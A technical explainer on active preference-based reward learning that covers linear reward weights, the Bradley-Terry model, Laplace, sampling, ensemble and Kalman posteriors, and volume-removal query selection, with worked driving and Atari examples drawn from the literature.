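# Choosing preference queries with a Gaussian or sampled posterior over linear reward weights

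## Learning reward weights from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning finds out what a person wants from a machine by showing the person pairs of options and asking which is better. A program that plans a route or writes an answer needs a reward, a number that is higher for behaviour the person likes more. People are poor at supplying such numbers directly, and often cannot demonstrate what they want either. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) observes that people cannot coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm at once, and that drivers can show a car how they drive but not how they would like it to drive.

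Suppose a car has to learn how one passenger wants it to drive. Sadigh described a stretch of driving, or trajectory, with five features: how near the car comes to the edge of the road, how well it keeps to its lane, its speed compared with the limit, its heading compared with the direction of the road, and how near it comes to another car. The program works out each of these at every time step and adds up the values, so a whole trajectory shrinks to a list of five numbers, φ. The learner then assumes that the passenger's reward is a weighted sum of the features:

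r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

The reward weights w are d numbers, one for each of the d features. A nervous passenger has a large negative weight on closeness to other cars, and one who is late for a train has a large positive weight on speed. The learner knows φ and has to find w.

Someone has to choose the features. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, a 2018 driving study, used seven features, adding a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) warn that a representative set is hard to design by hand, and if the set omits something the person cares about, there may be no w that reproduces the person's reward.

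For text, a neural network can supply the features, which are hard to list by hand. A language model turns its input into successive lists of numbers, layer by layer, and computes its output from the list in the last hidden layer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, uses that layer's numbers at the final token (the last word fragment) of a prompt and response as the features. It keeps the language model's parameters frozen and trains only small neural networks, called reward heads, on top. If a linear reward head, which is a single layer of weights, replaces them, the formula r = w·φ holds exactly as it did for the car, although d may now be in the thousands and no single feature has an obvious meaning. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) writes the reward of a response in this linear form, and *Reviving The Classics*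 (2025) fits preference data to embeddings that can come from a language model's output.

### From rewards to answers

A query shows the person two options, A and B. Subtracting the features of B from those of A gives the feature difference, z = φ(A) − φ(B), and the difference in reward between the options is then w·z. People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a model of how often they pick the option with the higher reward. Nearly all the work in this field uses the logistic choice model, also called Bradley-Terry after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

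P(person chooses A) = σ(w·z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When the rewards are equal the person picks at random, and as the gap widens the better option wins more and more reliably.

For example, suppose the reward has only two features, speed as a fraction of the limit and closeness to the nearest car on a scale from 0 to 1, and the passenger's weights are w = (2, −3). In option A the car overtakes, with features (0.9, 0.6). In option B it stays behind, with features (0.6, 0.1). The rewards are 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 for A and 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 for B. The feature difference is z = (0.3, 0.5), so w·z = 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and σ(−0.9) is about 0.29. The passenger prefers to stay behind but still chooses to overtake about 29% of the time.

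### What answers cannot reveal

Only the difference in reward enters the model. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory leaves each w·z the same, so no number of comparisons can detect the change. Comparisons also can't detect a change in the weight of a feature that always takes the same value in both options. In language tasks, the two responses often answer the same prompt, so any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

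Multiplying the passenger's weights w by any positive number changes the choice probabilities but not the ranking of trajectories. With w = (4, −6) the chance of choosing the overtaking falls from 29% to 14%, and with w = (20, −30) it is about one in eight thousand. A longer w therefore describes a more consistent person with the same tastes. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) makes this explicit by multiplying the reward by a rationality coefficient β, which expresses how reliably the person's choices follow their reward. The answers depend only on the product of β and w, so a person with strong preferences who answers carelessly can look the same as one with mild preferences who answers carefully.

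Robotics researchers usually bound the length of w by assumption. Sadigh starts from a uniform distribution over all w of length at most 1, reasoning that scale does not affect which trajectory the person prefers. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) imposes the same bound. The bound is convenient, but it limits how strong a preference the model can represent. If w has length at most 1, then w·z cannot exceed the length of z, which is about 0.58 in the passenger example. The model therefore cannot assign more than 64% probability to either answer on that query, however strong the passenger's preference is. Higher probabilities require larger features or a separate β.

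A Gaussian prior centres each weight on zero with a chosen variance, so long weight vectors are improbable but not impossible. A wide prior amounts to expecting a decisive person. Consistent answers lengthen the estimated weight vector, and contradictory answers shorten it. The prior also keeps the estimate finite when some w predicts every answer so far. Without the prior, a learner that maximised the probability of the answers would have no finite solution, because lengthening that w would always make them more probable. If a feature never differs between the two options, its weight keeps its prior distribution, provided that the prior treats the weights as independent.

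### The query loop

Given the choice model, Bayes' rule says how one answer changes the learner's beliefs:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w)

After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the probability that w gave to the answer, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the learner considers two candidates equally likely, a cautious passenger with w = (2, −3) and a bolder one with w = (3, −1), and the person chooses to stay behind. The cautious weights gave that answer a probability of 0.71 and the bold ones 0.40, so the candidates' probabilities become roughly 0.64 and 0.36. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in their paper on *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, point out that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. This limit is why it helps to choose the question carefully.

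If each answer depends only on w and the current query, the learner can update after every answer. It starts with a prior over w and maintains a posterior, the distribution over w given the answers so far, represented in practice as a Gaussian or a set of samples. It scores candidate queries with a query rule, asks the highest-scoring one, updates the posterior with Bayes' rule, and repeats. Volume removal and information gain favour queries that narrow down w, while Thompson sampling is aimed more at finding good behaviour quickly. Random querying, the usual baseline, picks from the available queries without scoring them. In Sadigh's study with human participants, each person answered ten queries, and the loop started from a reference distribution of driving weights instead of an uninformative prior.

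This way of choosing questions predates its use on robots. In earlier work on preference elicitation with noiseless answers, each reply ruled out every w on one side of a plane, and the learner looked for the question that would cut away most of the remaining region. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to moving systems and noisy answers in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, using volume removal as the query rule. Their learner also composed its own questions.

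### Where the candidate queries come from

Composing, or synthesising, a query means searching over everything that defines it. For the car, this covers the starting positions, the other vehicle's movements and the two courses of action that the passenger will compare. An optimiser adjusts all of these together until the score stops improving. This lets the learner stage situations that recorded driving almost never contains, such as a forced choice between two bad outcomes. The alternative is to prepare a large, fixed pool of queries beforehand, score every one and take the best.

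In simulated driving, Sadigh found that synthesis recovered the weights better than a search through a sampled set. This advantage disappeared when the algorithms could pick the feature difference z directly, without having to find two drivable trajectories that produced it. Sadigh's explanation is that a discrete set covers the low-dimensional space of feature differences well enough, and that searching a list, unlike continuous optimisation, cannot get stuck at a local optimum. Synthesis therefore seems to have helped by covering the space of trajectories better.

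Later work has tended to choose queries from a pool. Bıyık and Sadigh sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories, computed the feature differences once and reused them. Scoring time grows in proportion to the size of the pool, but each score takes little compute. The pool's quality limits what the learner can ask, so researchers choose its contents with some care. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* uses 7,000 queries generated from 19 plausible reward functions in 40 environments. The researchers had first discarded reward functions that, for instance, encouraged crashing. Every trajectory in that pool is the best one under some reward, so a person comparing two of them is in effect comparing two sets of weights. Pools are a natural fit for language models. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses a set of prompts that each come with two responses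 already written.

### One question at a time

The standard rules for choosing queries are greedy. They look one answer ahead and pick the query with the best immediate score, so choosing ten questions from 7,000 possible queries takes 70,000 scores. Ideally the learner would plan the whole series in advance, with a follow-up for every possible reply, but there are far too many plans to compare. Ten questions with two possible answers each give 1,023 points at which the plan must name a query, and with 7,000 options at each point, the number of plans has nearly four thousand digits. Bıyık and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method for it is known and most computer scientists expect none.

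Greedy selection has a performance guarantee for volume removal. Removing volume has diminishing returns, since a question is less useful the more the learner already knows. Sadigh uses this to prove that greedy selection removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible adaptive plan, if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, it may need three times as many questions to remove 95% as much volume. The proof ignores errors from sampling and imperfect optimisation, and it doesn't guarantee a good estimate of w.

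Even a greedy learner can keep people waiting while it updates and searches for the next query. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore chose queries in batches of ten. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries fails because near-copies of one good question all score well, and most become redundant after the first reply. Their most elaborate remedy starts from the 200 best candidates, finds the two that are most alike, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten remain. Batches generally need more answers in total, because the learner can't use the reply to one query to choose the others in the same batch, but they save time, particularly when several people can answer at once.

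### Measuring success

Three measures recur in this literature, and they can disagree. The first asks how close the learned weights ŵ are to the true ones, using the cosine of the angle between them:

alignment = (w_true·ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

The cosine between the estimated weights and w_true is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, which suits reward weights because their scale is partly a convention. Sadigh averages the cosine over the whole posterior, so uncertainty lowers the score, whereas Bıyık and Sadigh average the weights first and then take one cosine. Both versions require knowing w_true, so the measure can be used only with simulated people.

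Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs requires no such knowledge. This accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the person chose the option with the higher learned reward. Noise in real answers limits how high it can go. On the overtaking query above, even the exact weights would match the passenger's choice only 71% of the time. In simulation, researchers can avoid this limit by checking against the true preference instead of the noisy answer. Zhao and Jun require their learner to get the sign of w·z right on every pair in the pool, with high probability.

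The remaining measure is how much true reward the option or policy chosen by the learned weights earns, or how far it falls short of the best available. With real people, ratings can stand in for the true reward. Sadigh asked participants to score driving optimised for their learned weights against driving from altered ones. Zhao and Jun object that the usual version of this measure depends only on the worst prompt, and that a model can choose the best of three responses every time while misordering the other two. The complaint is fair for a reward model meant for ranking, but it matters less if the machine will only ever act on its first choice.

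High alignment does not guarantee good behaviour either. If the learner estimates ŵ = (1.7, −1) for the passenger whose true weights are (2, −3), the alignment is 0.90. But the learned rewards are 0.93 for overtaking and 0.92 for staying behind, so the car overtakes.

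## Keeping a cheap posterior over the weights

A learner that chooses its own questions has to update its posterior after every answer, often while the person waits. Fixed features reduce the computation this takes. The learner runs each option through the feature program or frozen network once and stores the resulting d numbers. Each answer then consists of a feature difference z and a yes or no, and only the d reward weights are unknown. If the lower layers were also trained, every new label would change the features of every earlier option, and the learner would have to recompute them.

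Fixed features also give the posterior exactly one peak, which a hill-climbing method can find from any starting point. The peak is unique because the log of the logistic choice probability is concave in w and the log of a Gaussian prior is strictly concave, which makes their sum strictly concave. With several trainable layers, the posterior over a network's weights isn't guaranteed to have a single peak.

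### Fitting a Gaussian at the peak

The exact posterior has no convenient formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Let y be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, let p = σ(w·z) be the predicted probability of y = 1, and let v be the prior variance of each weight. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

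L(w) = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] − ‖w‖²/(2v)

where the sum runs over the answers so far. The learner first looks for the w at which the slope of L is zero:

Σ (y − p) z − w/v = 0

Each answer pulls the weights along its own z, more strongly the more it differs from the prediction, while the prior pulls them back towards zero. Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a quadratic and moves to its maximum, usually takes only a few steps to find the weights where these pulls cancel.

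Next comes the curvature. Each answer adds p(1 − p) zzᵀ to the precision matrix, where zzᵀ is the d × d table of products of the entries of z:

Λ = I/v + Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of this same matrix. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model considers the two answers equally likely and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure of one, so a query whose answer the model can already predict adds almost nothing. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the peak, with covariance C = Λ⁻¹.

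Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, explain the method as a second-order Taylor expansion of the training loss around its minimum. The first-order term is zero there, so the loss is approximately quadratic, and a distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian.

Suppose there is one weight with prior variance 4, the query has z = 1, and the person answers "yes". The posterior peak satisfies 1 − σ(w) = w/4, which gives w ≈ 1.04. At that point p is about 0.74 and p(1 − p) is about 0.19, so the precision rises from 0.25 to 0.44 and the variance falls from 4 to 2.26. This one answer moves the estimate by about half a prior standard deviation and removes about 44% of the variance.

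Numerical integration gives a mean of 1.21 and a variance of 2.53 for the exact posterior. The Gaussian approximation is off because the exact posterior is skewed. A "yes" is strong evidence against large negative weights but does little to distinguish w = 2 from w = 5, so the exact posterior has a longer tail on the positive side, and a symmetric curve fitted at the peak misses part of it. The error barely changes the probability that w is negative, which is 22% under the exact posterior and 24% under the approximation.

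The Gaussian is convenient because two numbers summarize any candidate query. If w is Gaussian, then so is w·z, with mean m equal to the dot product of z with the peak and variance s² = zᵀCz. When m is near zero, a large s² means that some plausible weights give the first option a much higher reward than the second and others give it a much lower one, while a small s² means that the plausible weights give both options about the same reward.

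### One more answer

Inverting a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, but the learner need not do it from scratch each time. A single answer changes the precision by a multiple of zzᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula carries that change straight through to the covariance. With a = p(1 − p),

C_new = C − a (Cz)(Cz)ᵀ / (1 + a zᵀCz)

Most of the work in an update is one matrix-vector product and one outer product, each with d² multiplications. For the 4,096 features of a fairly large language model, C has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. An update needs tens of millions of multiplications, compared with roughly 69 billion for a fresh inversion. While there are fewer answers than features, the learner can save more by storing the feature differences and a square matrix with one row per answer instead of C. For a hundred answers, it then stores about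 420,000 numbers.

For the two-feature passenger, with a prior variance of 4 on both weights and z = (0.3, 0.5), the choice to stay behind moves the estimate from (0, 0) to (−0.45, −0.75). The passenger's true weights are (2, −3), so the speed estimate has moved in the wrong direction. One answer can only move the estimate along Cz, which at the start points the same way as z, and it cannot show which feature was responsible. The covariance matrix reflects this ambiguity. The two variances fall to 3.74 and 3.29, and a covariance of −0.43 appears between the weights, which means that if the passenger does like speed, closeness to other cars must bother them more than the estimate suggests. The variance at right angles to z is still 4. A learner that stored only the two variances would lose the link between the weights and could not tell which question to ask next.

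The shortcut only approximates a full refit. Each factor p(1 − p) depends on the current estimate of w, so the factors for old answers should change when the peak moves. In the one-weight case, a second "yes" to the same question moves the peak to 1.48, which lowers the first answer's factor from 0.19 to 0.15. A full refit gives a variance of 1.81. A learner that keeps the old factor and uses the previous Gaussian as its prior gets 1.68, which is slightly too small. Occasionally refitting from the stored answers corrects this error.

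Some researchers drop the factor p(1 − p). *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in language-model reward models, follows earlier work in adding plain zzᵀ for each answer, which removes the need to revisit old terms. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, this gives every answer at least four times its proper weight. In the one-weight case, the variance is 0.80 instead of 2.26. The omission matters because the true factors differ between answers, and without them a question with an obvious answer shrinks the posterior as much as an open one does. A common factor of four would not matter to a rule that only ranks queries, and the researchers multiply the standard deviation by a chosen constant anyway.

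### Few answers and many weights

The Laplace approximation improves as answers accumulate, because the likelihood becomes closer to a Gaussian near its peak. The number of answers needed depends on the number of weights, d. Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, proves that in general the number of observations, n, has to be much larger than d². For logistic regression with Gaussian features, which is the preference model with randomly drawn queries, she bounds the error in powers of d/√n.

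With five hand-designed features, d² is 25, so a few hundred answers would meet the condition. With 64 features, d² is about 4,100, and with 4,096 features it is nearly 17 million, more than the number of labels in almost any preference dataset. Active learning is meant for the early stage, when there are only tens or hundreds of answers, so a learner using language-model features will never come close to meeting the theorem's condition. Katsevich also derives a skew correction that provably improves the accuracy by an order of magnitude, but query rules based on m and s² would have to be changed to use it.

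The Gaussian prior limits the approximation error, because the answers depend on w only through the feature differences of the queries asked. With 100 answers and 4,096 weights, at least 3,996 independent directions have no data, and along them the posterior is the prior, which is exactly Gaussian. The approximation error is therefore confined to the at most 100 directions that the queries cover. In the other directions, the problem is lack of data. For a new query, s² will consist mostly of the prior variance times the squared length of the part of z that earlier queries did not cover. Early on, then, a query is rated uncertain largely because its features are unusual or large, and the scaling of the features can decide which queries seem worth asking.

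Researchers who work with neural reward models reduce d by restricting the posterior to the last layer. Cercola and colleagues use a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language-model backbone, compute the exact curvature for the head alone, and draw from the resulting Gaussian for a form of Thompson sampling. They leave out the rest of the network because computing the curvature needs a full pass over a growing dataset, its storage grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the matrix may not be a valid precision matrix, since the loss can have negative curvature outside the last layer. Their backbone, Pythia-70M, has roughly 70 million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries, compared with 262,144 for the head.

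### Drawing samples instead

A learner can also skip the Gaussian and represent the posterior by a list of weight vectors drawn from it. The usual tool is Metropolis sampling, a random walk that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability:

1. Start from some weight vector w.
2. Propose a new vector w′ by adding a little random noise to w.
3. Compute the ratio of the posterior probability of w′ to that of w.
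4. Move to w′ if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current position and return to step 2.

Only the ratio of posterior probabilities matters, so the constant that makes the posterior sum to one cancels out. Suppose the cautious and bold passengers' weights, (2, −3) and (3, −1), have equal prior probability. After the passenger has chosen to stay behind, a walker at the cautious weights accepts a proposed jump to the bold ones 56% of the time, since 0.40/0.71 ≈ 0.56, and a walker at the bold weights always accepts the jump back.

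For each proposal w′, the sampler computes the probability of every answer so far. With stored feature differences, that takes one dot product per answer, so 50 answers about a car with five features take 250 multiplications. The sampler doesn't need to find the posterior's peak or compute its curvature, and it reproduces skewed posteriors accurately if it runs for long enough. It also handles the hard bound that Sadigh and others impose on the length of w. Under that prior, the most probable weights often lie on the edge of the permitted ball, where the posterior's slope is not zero and a Gaussian fitted at the peak makes little sense.

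Using samples also takes little computation. The mean and variance of w·z over the samples approximate m and s², and averaging σ(w·z) gives the predicted answer directly. With 4,096 features, computing zᵀCz takes almost 17 million multiplications per candidate query, while dot products with 100 samples take about 410,000. It can therefore be worth drawing samples even when the learner already has a Gaussian posterior.

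*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used stored features to speed up sampling from the posterior. Earlier Bayesian methods that inferred rewards from demonstrations had to find the best behaviour under each proposed reward, which for an Atari game took more than ten hours of reinforcement learning per sample. The paper's method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), used preferences between recorded games instead. The researchers trained a network to turn game frames into 64 features, using tasks that included predicting the player's action from successive frames and estimating the time between two frames, and then froze it. The reward of a whole game is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all frames, so they computed Φ once per recording and never ran the network again.

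Twelve ranked recordings gave 66 pairwise preferences. Evaluating each proposal took 12 dot products of length 64, and an ordinary laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes without using its GPU. An earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), reported generating tens of thousands of samples in minutes.

Brown and colleagues used the samples mainly to judge policies, which exposed a bad policy in one game but not in another. In Beam Rider, a player that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out, and its mean score under the sampled reward functions was far above those of four partially trained players. But its scores varied widely across samples, and its fifth-percentile score was −1,557, against 31.5 for the best of the four. In Seaquest, the do-nothing player's fifth-percentile score was 842.5, while the partially trained players had about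 25 or less, so the posterior wrongly ranked it above them with high confidence. Adding one ranked recording of the idle player and sampling again moved it to last place.

A random walk can produce many samples that carry little independent information. In the game experiments, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth, leaving 9,750 weight vectors. They fixed the length of w at 1 and mostly used noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. In 64 dimensions, such a step covers a distance of about 0.04, and twenty steps cover only about 0.18 even if the sampler accepts every proposal. If the plausible weights spread over much of the sphere, where opposite points are 2 apart, neighbouring samples will be nearly identical and the effective sample size will be far below 9,750. Larger steps explore faster, but the sampler rejects more of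 them, and this trade-off worsens as the dimension d grows. The researchers state that their safety bounds hold only if the features and preferences are good and the sampler mixes rapidly, meaning that its samples stop depending on the starting point within the run.

### Ensembles of heads

Most reward models for language models give a single score with no measure of uncertainty. According to *RewardUQ*, researchers who want such a measure most often use an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose disagreement indicates the uncertainty. To save computation, some train only small reward heads on the same frozen features. The heads then serve as posterior samples. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the average of its heads' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

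An ensemble of linear heads gives no measure of uncertainty if every head is trained to convergence on the same answers with the same penalty. The posterior has a single peak, so the heads all reach the same weights and their spread is zero, however few answers there are. The heads can be made to disagree by, for example, resampling the answers separately for each head, using nonlinear heads that converge to different weights, or giving each head its own random anchor. *RewardUQ* uses small nonlinear heads and penalises each for moving away from its own random starting weights. In a linear head, such a penalty would leave the weights at their starting values in every direction the data do not constrain. The spread there would match the spread of the starting weights, much as an unqueried direction keeps its prior variance in the Laplace approximation.

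Another problem for ensembles is that comparisons cannot identify a constant added to every reward. Two heads can agree on every comparison and still differ by 10 on every response, so the standard deviation of their rewards would greatly overstate the uncertainty about preferences. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a second penalty that keeps each head's rewards centred on zero. The constant cancels in the reward difference between two options (w·z in the linear case), so measuring the spread of that difference also avoids the problem.

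On 4,096 features, an ensemble of 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units (the size used in *RewardUQ*), has about 10.8 million parameters, only about a third fewer than the 16.8 million entries in a Gaussian's covariance matrix. Twenty heads also give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Even if they were independent samples from a Gaussian posterior, the estimated standard deviation for a given query would typically be off by about 16%, or about 35% with five heads. A rule that scores thousands of queries and takes the highest will therefore tend to pick those whose uncertainty the ensemble overestimates.

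Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five networks. Policies trained on the ensemble's reward scored zero in Seaquest, compared with more than 600 for Bayesian REX, but scored slightly higher than Bayesian REX in Space Invaders. The ensemble correctly ranked the idle Beam Rider player last by average score, whereas Bayesian REX had ranked it first. In Breakout, however, the ensemble rated a player with a score of 2 above one with a score of 43. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the posterior, because the ensemble lacked the extra training tasks that had shaped Bayesian REX's features.

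### Kalman filtering in a subspace

A learner can let the whole network vary, not just the last layer, by restricting the changes to a limited number of directions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a Gaussian over 200 coefficients, each of which shifts all the parameters of a small reward network along one direction. To find the directions, they train the network on eight labelled comparisons, save 200 snapshots of its parameters during training, and extract the main axes along which the snapshots vary. The covariance has 40,000 entries regardless of the network's size. Random directions also work, and do as well or better when there are enough of them.

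They update the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter, a method from navigation and signal processing that approximates a curved relationship by a straight line at the current estimate. For a linear reward head, the filter would take this form:

h = p(1 − p) z

k = Ch / (hᵀCh + V)

mean ← mean + k (y − p)

C ← C − k hᵀC

The vector h gives the change in the predicted probability per unit change in each weight, and V is the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. The gain k sets how far the prediction error y − p moves each weight. The filter updates the weights without searching for the posterior's peak, and it discards each answer after use. Zhou and Biyik repeat the straight-line approximation five times per answer to improve accuracy, and add a little variance in every direction at each step so that new answers keep moving the weights.

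The choice of V matters a good deal. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), and with that value the filter adds the same precision as the Laplace rule, evaluated at the old estimate. Zhou and Biyik fix V at 0.07 instead. For an evenly balanced query, this makes one answer add more than three times as much precision. In the one-weight case, with prior variance 4 and a single "yes", the methods compare as follows:

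| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.21 | 2.53 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.04 | 2.26 |
| Laplace without the factor p(1 − p) | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| One Kalman step, V = 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One Kalman step, V = 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.88 |

Zhou and Biyik tuned V together with the prior variance and found the filter sensitive to both. With a wide prior and a small V, accuracy on new comparisons rose for a few queries and then steadily declined. With a narrow prior and a large V, accuracy barely improved.

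On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, the filter took 12 minutes, a Laplace approximation over the whole network took 355 minutes, and Metropolis-style sampling of the last layer took 780 minutes. Both competitors retrained the network on all the data after every answer, so their times don't apply to methods that freeze the features. The filter fitted held-out comparisons about as well as last-layer sampling and better than the Laplace version. It also had the smallest gap between predicted and observed frequencies on the one task where the researchers measured calibration. With the filter's posterior, choosing queries by information gain was not significantly better than choosing them at random, though it was clearly better with an ensemble that fitted less well overall. The single-peaked Gaussian also suits one person better than a crowd with conflicting tastes, and the researchers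 say it is still open whether the method will work for reward models as large as a language model.

### Uncertainty about the frozen layers

A posterior over the last layer treats the features as fixed. If the frozen network assigns the same features to an honest answer and a subtly dishonest one, then z = 0 and s² = 0. The model gives each answer a 1/2 probability of being preferred, and a label for the pair would not change the posterior. Labeling other pairs may not reveal that the features are inadequate, because the term p(1 − p) zzᵀ narrows the Gaussian after every informative query, even when no w fits the answers. The posterior can therefore become overconfident about weights that are only the best available.

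Training the features on the same labels also distorts the posterior. Brown and colleagues trained their 64 features partly on the rankings of the 12 recordings, then reused those rankings to sample w. The posterior over w did not account for the fact that the features had already been trained to fit those rankings.

*RewardUQ* is the broadest test of such methods on language models. The researchers trained a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of 20 small heads, and two methods that also adjust the language model itself, using preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. They then tested all four on RewardBench, a separate benchmark of response pairs. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by stated probability and averaged the gap between that probability and how often the predictions came true. The gap was mostly below 0.10. The upper and lower bounds did better, with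 average violations typically below 0.04, although violations rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

These figures are encouraging, but they are a mild test for active learning. The researchers chose each method's settings partly for good calibration on validation data. Their measure for the bounds penalises only those that are too tight, so very wide bounds would pass. The researchers' bounds are wider than necessary because they add the uncertainties of the two responses as if the errors never cancelled, whereas s² for the feature difference accounts for this. Results from a head trained on 62,000 comparisons also may not carry over to one trained on 50.

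The choice of frozen network mattered more than the choice between the two kinds of head. Both heads worked much better on language models already tuned as reward models, on about 26 million preference pairs, than on general-purpose ones, where they fell behind the methods that could adjust the network. The Bayesian linear head achieved the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, but its advantage was greatest on the reward models, whose features had already been improved by training on other people's preference labels.

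## Volume removal

Every query divides the space of possible weights in two. The boundary is the plane w·z = 0, which passes through the origin perpendicular to z and contains the weights that give both options the same reward. Weights on one side favour the first option and weights on the other favour the second, so an error-free answer would eliminate one side entirely. After several such answers, the remaining weights would form what Bıyık calls a feasible set, the region where all the remaining half-spaces overlap. The best question cuts this region into equal parts, because either answer then eliminates half of it, and ten such cuts leave less than a thousandth.

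Real answers are noisy, so an answer only reduces the density at each w, almost to zero for w far on the wrong side of the plane and hardly at all for w far on the right side. Sadigh and colleagues score the cut by adding up the density that the answer removes, before Bayes' rule rescales what is left. The total density is the "volume" in the rule's name.

The cautious and bold passengers start with equal shares of 0.5. Choosing to stay behind multiplies those shares by 0.71 and 0.40 respectively, leaving a total of 0.56, so the answer removes 0.44 of the volume. D-optimal design also shrinks a volume, but it is the volume of the Gaussian posterior after rescaling.

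### The score for a pair

Let p be the predicted probability of the first answer, averaged over the posterior. With M posterior samples,

p ≈ (σ(w₁·z) + … + σ(w_M·z)) / M

where w₁ to w_M are now whole weight vectors. If the person gives the first answer, the volume left is exactly p, so the answer removes 1 − p. The second answer removes p. The learner expects the first answer with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the expected removal is

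p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The score peaks at 0.5 when p = 1/2. Sadigh instead maximises the smaller of the volumes that the two possible answers would remove, which protects against getting the less helpful answer, and proves that this ranks pairs in the same order as the score. Both quantities depend only on how close p is to 1/2.

For pairs, volume removal ranks queries exactly as the entropy of the predicted answer does, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of the two answers. Both scores rise as p approaches 1/2, so volume removal selects the query whose answer the model is least able to predict. Bıyık and Sadigh point out the link to entropy, but they call the quantity the conditional entropy of the answer given w. That term normally means the average noise in a person's answers when their weights are already known, which the score does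 not measure.

With three or more options, expected removal and entropy can rank queries differently. A query whose options have predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an expected removal of 0.50 and an entropy of 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the expected removal is lower, at 0.47, but the entropy is higher, at 1.18 bits.

### Three queries

Now suppose only two weight vectors are possible, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally likely. The learner can ask one of three queries:

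| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature difference z | (0, 0) | (2.94, −2.94) | (2.20, −0.85) |
| Chance of first answer under (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of first answer under (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average, p | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score, 2p(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Probability of (1, 0) after first answer | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Probability of (1, 0) after second answer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

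Query A shows the person the same option twice, or two options with the same features. The person is equally likely to choose either, so the learner gains no information from the answer. The answer to query B nearly determines which weights are right. Query C is less decisive than B but still informative. Under volume removal, A and B tie for first place and C comes last.

A and B tie because the score measures volume before rescaling. The answer to A halves the density of both candidates, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling then restores both densities to their previous values. The answer to B also removes half the volume, but nearly all of it comes from one candidate.

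### Identical options

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query with identical options always reaches the highest possible score. In a query with K options, let p_k be the predicted probability that the person picks option k. The expected removal is

Σ p_k(1 − p_k) = 1 − Σ p_k²

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/K, when they are all equal. No query can therefore score above 1 − 1/K. A query with identical options reaches this limit, because every w gives each option a probability of 1/K.

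The printed proof squares the probabilities under each w and then averages, whereas the score computed from samples averages first and then squares. The limit is 1 − 1/K either way, but the order matters for other queries. Squaring first would give B a score of 0.095, and a query like A would no longer tie with one like B, as it does in the paper's example.

### Which likelihood the original method used

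The theorem depends on the logistic choice model. Sadigh describes the person with that model, but the algorithm in the thesis updates the posterior with a simpler function. For the first answer it is

f(w) = min(1, e^(w·z))

and for the second answer z changes sign. This function always reaches its maximum at w = 0, which gives the sampler's random walk a ready starting point, while finding the peak under the logistic takes a separate optimisation. Bıyık and Sadigh use the same shortcut to speed up sampling.

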